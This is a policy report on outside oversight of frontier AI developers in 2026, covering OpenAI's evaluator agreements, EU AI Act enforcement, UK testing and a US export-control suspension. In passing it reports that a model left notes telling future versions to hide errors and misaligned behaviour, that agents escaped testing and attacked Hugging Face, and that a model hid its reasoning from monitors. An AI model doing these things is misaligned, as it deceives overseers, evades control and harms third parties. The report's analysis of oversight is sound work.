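Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed of the four. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside the company studying subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it, or later models, under human control. OpenAI has some reason to worry about this. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

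Apollo will test four claims, which Zvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim affects how much anyone can conclude about the third. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces in its reasoning, finding nothing in a search of internal records is much less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol, which makes this a current concern.

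The researchers will see relevant training code and data, records of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitoring. They can also query intermediate versions of the models. This access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

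Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

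Stricter rules apply to what Apollo learns from employees. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's researchers may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. The researchers must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at OpenAI who approaches them. They can't publish information from any discussion with staff unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

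Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team saw a model hiding its mistakes and kept training it. Apollo could publish this if it found the episode in the training records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

This is better than a rule that also kept the refusal secret. But OpenAI would learn from Apollo's request what somebody had disclosed. With a short list of approved employees, managers might guess who it was, and an engineer who realizes this may disclose less.

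### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, which matters because an assessor who can only answer the developer's questions will tend to find the problems the developer already expects. It can sample saved versions of the model, read records of training and tests, and run experiments to draw out bad behaviour.

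OpenAI chose to limit METR's first assessment to a single run. It acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Their agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is preliminary until they settle its scope.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after pretraining. It will have access to results and to the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a significant restriction because so much of the danger now lies in internal deployment.

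OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results inform decisions to release a model. This part of the planned work comes closest to examining OpenAI's brakes, because it concerns what the company does with bad results.

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its model is different from evaluating the developer.

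### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics responded to the agreements almost immediately, and their main complaint is well founded. The assessors don't have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use with one another. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms it cites come mostly from the assessors and OpenAI.)

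The three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October see the terms as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. He distinguished embedded auditing from hiring outsiders "to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni recalled that evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer.

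Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals make the limits on interviews more worrying, because an assessor can't learn much from people who are afraid to talk. Balesni says former colleagues fear that the company will search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

In its announcement, OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for outside assessment of safety controls. Zvi finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, but notes that the announcement left out Altman's much stronger pledge.

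The companies have reasons for caution. Evaluators' staff could carry trade secrets to rivals, a concern Reuters reported in October, and METR works with several competing developers. Evaluators could also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public infrastructure, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that kept unpublished training methods or model weights on its own systems would become an attractive target.

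OpenAI has already shown one way to manage these risks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them devices that never left the building. Precautions like these protect secrets without limiting which questions assessors can ask, and they are no reason to stop assessors from choosing whom to interview.

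The November terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect, by letting Apollo tell readers when cuts weaken its case. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

Another argument for the agreements is that they give outsiders more time. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had six days on site, up from the two they were first offered. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their visit came to 18 person-days, while Apollo's six researchers will have about 500 if they work full time for four months.

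OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can already ask to interview employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo wants employee-level access but calls the pilot an ambitious first step toward it. This defence is fair for now, but it will be less convincing if the second round has the same restrictions, because by then OpenAI will have had months to see whether the assessors leak anything.

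The topics of the four projects are a larger weakness than the lack of access to Slack. As Zvi points out, none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Much of what went wrong in 2026 wouldn't show up in a model's training records, such as executives rejecting the early warning about monitoring and the company responding slowly to the September breach. An assessor would learn about these problems from emails, messages and interviews.

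### The comparison with bank supervisors

Embedded evaluators resemble the government examiners who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assigns teams of examiners to the biggest national banks. These examiners learn over years how a bank works, can see problems before they appear in its public accounts, and can ask questions without waiting for a scandal. Like a bank, an AI company has information that outsiders can't easily obtain and can harm people who never dealt with it.

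Banks pay the fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them, so industry money doesn't by itself make oversight worthless. But a bank can't choose its examiner or refuse to pay. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission to return next year is in a much weaker position, even if it takes no money.

The comparison fails mainly because Apollo lacks a bank examiner's powers. Its strongest sanction is a critical report, parts of which OpenAI may redact. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its governance, and didn't lift the limit until 2025. That limit was a brake in this report's sense, and the bank could not waive the condition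 for lifting it.

Supervisors can have legal powers and still not use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Embedded AI evaluators could also act too late if they ever get similar powers, especially since an AI model can do harm within minutes.

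Evaluators can publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank are normally confidential. Investors, customers and lawmakers can react to what evaluators publish. Because publication is the only pressure evaluators can apply, the rules on redaction are especially important.

### Audits under state law

State legislatures could give outside checks the legal backing that the November agreements lack. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would write the bill into federal law, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

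An annual audit differs from OpenAI's agreements because the developer can't skip it, but it is poorly suited to catching a dangerous model before release. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later. At that pace, a yearly auditor would examine some models after their successors had come out. The audit is more useful for checking a company's habits, such as whether staff answered alerts on time or whether executives waited for the safety evidence before approving a launch.

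How much an audit can find also depends on whose rules the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy, the company can pass easily by setting a threshold as lenient as xAI's for dishonesty. A bad finding can stop training or release only if the law requires the developer to fix the fault before continuing, or lets a regulator demand it. Otherwise, the main consequences are embarrassment and evidence for a later lawsuit.

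The version of California's SB 813 that legislators considered in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary. To get a certificate, a developer would have to satisfy the organization that it was controlling risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model. In return, the developer would get some protection from lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The organization could withdraw the certificate if a model no longer met the requirements.

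A developer that lost its certificate would therefore lose its legal protection but could keep offering the model. Keeping that protection might be a strong incentive for a company that fears large damages claims. An obvious risk is that if several private organizations compete for developers' business, a developer can choose the one with the easiest requirements. The attorney general's power to revoke a designation would have to be credible enough to prevent this.

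In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covered, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A bad finding about a developer would have no consequence under the bill. It is meant to make the audits that other laws require more trustworthy, which will matter more once such laws exist. Only a few organizations can now assess a frontier model competently, and an auditor who performs badly may have little to lose.

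### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body. It could remove one excuse for limiting assessors' access, which is that nobody has agreed on what an embedded evaluation should involve. A standard could set a minimum level of access, specify who chooses the interviewees, and require every report to disclose its redactions. Assessors would then no longer have to negotiate each point with a company that can decline to sign.

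Some disputes over secrecy may also have technical solutions that a standard could spread. MINT Lab describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. In a related post, researchers at Google DeepMind write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts keeps a developer from training its model on them. This method works for a fixed set of questions but can't replace reading internal messages or interviewing staff.

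The obvious objection is that the three companies would be writing the standards by which others judge them. But industry standards aren't always weak, and the companies know more than anyone else about how their systems fail. In American accounting, a private board writes the standards that listed companies follow. That board is independent of the companies, however, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, recognizes and can enforce its standards. An AI standards body without a similar arrangement would depend on its founders' willingness to accept rules that slow them down, and it would have no authority over a developer that declined to join.

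## The European Union: a regulator that can restrict a model

The European Union's AI Act binds developers whether or not they join a standards body or invite assessors in. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict a frontier model in the EU, order its withdrawal or recall, and fine its developer. By early December the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power, which is to demand information.

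### Which models the rules cover

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

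The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

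### From questions to a recall

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these models. The Act gives the Commission and the office four powers, which become more severe from one to the next:

1. Information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a company's safety documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. It sets a deadline and can fine the company for incomplete or misleading answers.
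2. Evaluation. Under Article 92, the office can test the model if the information it received is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is one possible trigger. The office has to consult a board of member states' representatives first.
3. Measures. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
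4. A fine, under Article 101.

The office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before using any of the first three powers. If, during a dialogue about measures, the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

The Commission can seek much deeper access for an evaluation than outside assessors have negotiated. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let it ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging that would show what the testers did. Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's and then granted less, but a company that refuses the Commission faces a fine.

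The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all have recent agreements with OpenAI, so some of the people who know frontier models best may be hard to appoint.

The wording of Article 93 affects how quickly the Commission could act against a model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only meet the general condition that the measure is necessary and appropriate. On the text alone, the Commission could therefore order a recall without testing the model. A company would probably challenge that in the EU's courts as disproportionate, and test results would strengthen the Commission's case.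 The article calls all these orders "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined.

The fastest brake is an interim measure under the procedural rules. The Commission can order one, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can act before opening formal proceedings and needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. It could not use this route against a dangerous model if the company had followed all the rules.

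Article 93 sets no standard for lifting a restriction. Unless the Commission wrote one into its decision, the company would have no way to know when it could resume.

### The size of the fine

A company with inadequate safety measures can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. If *T* is the company's turnover in the previous financial year, then

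maximum fine = max(€15 million, 0.03 × *T*)

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is 3% of that, or €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is lighter for a company that is growing quickly. If the company's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of its current annual turnover. Losing European customers could cost such a company much more, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger threat.

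### What the Code of Practice asks of a company

The Act describes the duties in general terms. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns them into procedures, and companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted its safety and security chapter.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way, which *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) confirms is allowed.

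The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four duties:

- Oversight of the whole process, which normally belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents. This goes to executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring, which goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also run research or product development.
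- Assurance, meaning a check for the board on whether the process is adequate. An internal audit department usually provides it, with outside auditors where appropriate.

The third and fourth duties would fill the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, when hardly any company had given anyone the job of objecting. But the Code lets companies adapt the scheme to their own structure and gives neither the monitor nor the auditor a veto.

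The rule on when to stop is broader than the one in most company policies. Signatories promise not to continue developing, offering or using a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must deal with them before it proceeds, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. It must then assess the risks again.

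The weakness is that each company defines the risk levels it considers acceptable. The AI Office can challenge those definitions, because signatories must send it their full safety framework, but it would have to do so company by company. A company can therefore sign this chapter and still start with a threshold as lenient as xAI's for dishonesty.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office on a serious incident. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

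| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a first report on this schedule would have been due by 25 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying both companies reported their incidents before making them public.

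A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company is slow to notice it. Some of the break-ins Anthropic found in July dated back to April.

### How OpenAI assigns the duties

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework is a public summary of the document that signatories give the AI Office. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, is responsible for following the Code, and the American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California.

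Set beside the Code's four duties, the published assignments are incomplete:

| Duty in the Code | OpenAI's published assignment |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Ownership | No named executive |
| Support and monitoring | Legal and compliance reviews, with no named executive |
| Assurance | Outside audits of information security, but none of the risk process as a whole |

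The Irish board has a clear written duty, but it is uncertain what the board could do about a model that the parent company is training in the United States. OpenAI gives the board oversight but does not mention a power to veto a release. The company refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployment. Under that framework, the chief executive or a designee decides.

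OpenAI does name the people who can propose changes to the document: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the Irish board and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

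OpenAI also reviews the whole framework at least once every 12 months. It produces a Model Report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model hasn't materially changed, if a more capable one is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A serious incident can require an earlier update.

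The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the older Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. For hacking, the highest of the newer framework's three risk tiers is worded almost the same as the Critical level that Astra reached. But OpenAI doesn't attach a particular safeguard to each tier, so reaching the top one doesn't trigger any specific brake.

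OpenAI's stopping rule is also narrower than the Code's. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards, but it doesn't explicitly promise to halt development. It does say that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that a riskier one might not be. The process covers released models, and internal models only "in some cases", when the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

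Outside testing is another difference. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, says the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code has exceptions, for instance for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. OpenAI already uses outside testers, so the difference would matter mostly if it stopped using them.

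### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, 27 days after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

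On 9 October Virkkunen told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

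The Commission sent the two companies a second round of questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture even though the companies had reported incidents. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing.

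The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

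Formal proceedings of this kind are a step toward a fine. The Commission can evaluate or restrict a model without opening them, so the wait until January doesn't prevent it from using its stronger powers. There is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model, ordered any measure, used its urgent powers or imposed a fine under these rules.

Virkkunen told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI had released Astra a month earlier with its highest rating for hacking. OpenAI would answer that it had kept the dangerous abilities from most users, and that restriction may well satisfy the Act. But nobody outside the Commission knows whether the office examined that claim.

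### Models that stay inside the company

The incidents that prompted these questions happened during testing, which the Act may not cover. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, which excludes models used "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities" before their release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests.

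There are also good arguments that the duties apply before release. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The mention of development would mean little if the duties began only at release. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its main pretraining run. On this reading, a company that plans to sell a model in the EU has to manage the risks of training it.

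The Commission has taken a middle position. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

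This would let the Commission punish an escape, and the threat of this might make companies build better sandboxes. But it is a poor brake, because the rules would apply only after the model had escaped. The official's example is also less clear than he suggested, because Soares describes Hugging Face as an American platform, and months after the attack the Commission was still asking whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU.

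The EU would find it even harder to restrict a model that its developer never sells. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company might keep a future model permanently for its own AI research. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The recital's next sentence, about models with systemic risk, seems to narrow that exception, but no court has decided by how much. The company could argue that it never placed the model on the EU market.

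Even if the Act applies, the Commission's most severe measures are better suited to a product than to a training run, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model limits its availability to others. An order to reduce systemic risk might require better containment during training. But a company training in the United States could resist, and the Commission's main leverage would be fines and access to the European market. The Code covers development more clearly than these powers do, but signing it is voluntary.

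### Staff and time

The AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The numbers had hardly changed since June, when Agence Europe published *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. By comparison, Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work in November.

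This is too few people to follow every frontier model closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who says about 35 people work on enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since only a handful of companies were involved in the most serious incidents of 2026. The office can also draw on its Scientific Panel and hired experts. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could be particularly useful because employees see problems that a formal request might not reveal.

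So far the office has moved much more slowly than the companies. It received the second set of replies 134 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In that time, OpenAI paused and resumed training twice and released Astra, while Google released two frontier models. Some of the delay is unavoidable. The Commission's powers began 20 days after the attack, and it must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. It also needs decisions that will hold up in court, because an early defeat over testing could leave it unable to deal with the next escape.

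The interim powers are for emergencies, but the Commission can use them only if it knows an emergency is happening. It doesn't monitor companies' training runs, and it relies on reports from companies that sometimes discover their own incidents months later. It is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Those tests could reveal a dangerous ability in a finished model, but they would not have detected the July attack while it was happening.

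A group of civil society organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to support the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their letter, which Uuk summarizes, also asks the EU to develop the ability to verify companies' claims about themselves. The second request is more urgent because the Commission can't justify removing a model if it has only the company's account of what the model does.

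Politics could slow enforcement too. President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Touzet argues that the first three to six months of enforcement will influence how the EU acts for years. The sixth month ends on 2 February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would still fall within that period.

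### The UK's institute

The UK has more experience testing frontier models than the EU but no comparable powers. Its AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no legal right to demand a model or block its release. It depends on companies' cooperation, which has often been good. In May 2026 it was the only European authority to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

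The Commission has since gained the right to insist on access. The institute's advantage is its skill, and partners who cooperate voluntarily may show it things they would contest in a formal investigation. But when it found that Astra sometimes attempted supply-chain attacks in simulation, it could only report the result to OpenAI, which released the model anyway. If the AI Office had found the same behaviour in a model on sale in the EU, the Commission could have used the finding as grounds to demand changes.

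## The United States: voluntary review, government holds and proposed powers to stop a model

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In early December 2026, no federal law explicitly allowed an agency to stop the training or release of a frontier model. But in June, seven weeks before the European Commission's powers began, the government had used export-control law to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market worldwide. The government's other arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

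### Voluntary review and the White House accord

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House had dropped plans to sign an earlier version in May, when Trump worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The final order allows the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90 in the earlier version.

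Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the review works:

1. A developer chooses to submit a model.
2. Federal agencies measure its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
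4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order binds federal agencies but not developers. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the scheme. It doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the government can't use it to block a release, even if the model does badly in the tests.

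The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear.

The government's most experienced testers of frontier models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI were taking part by June, The Next Web reported. CAISI can tell a company or another agency what it found, but it has no power to block a release.

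The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

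Trump said at the signing that he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is presumably that overseer, but it isn't clear what he could do if a company broke its commitments.

### Who suspended Fable 5

The Commerce Department restricted the model and Anthropic switched it off. The department had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for everyone. The sequence was:

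- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted defenders.
- 12 June: Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models. The restriction extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.
- 26 June: Lutnick exempted those employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5.
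- 30 June: Commerce withdrew the restrictions on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available again.

The restrictions therefore lasted 18 days, and they began when the model had been out for three.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes routine defensive work in which the model identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

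If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have had only the company's technical account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. That seems right if any narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

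### The disputed legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

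The second ground doesn't fit the letter well, because that regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. A larger problem is that using a model may not count as an export at all. Commerce had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules, provided no technology or source code was transferred, and said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department doesn't have that power yet.

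Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best reply, which is that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. A rival could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has warned about this. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's reply one.

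Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. This theory would avoid the question of whether the user had received anything, but the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

Courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later with the case still pending. Unless a court rules, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

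### What ended the suspension

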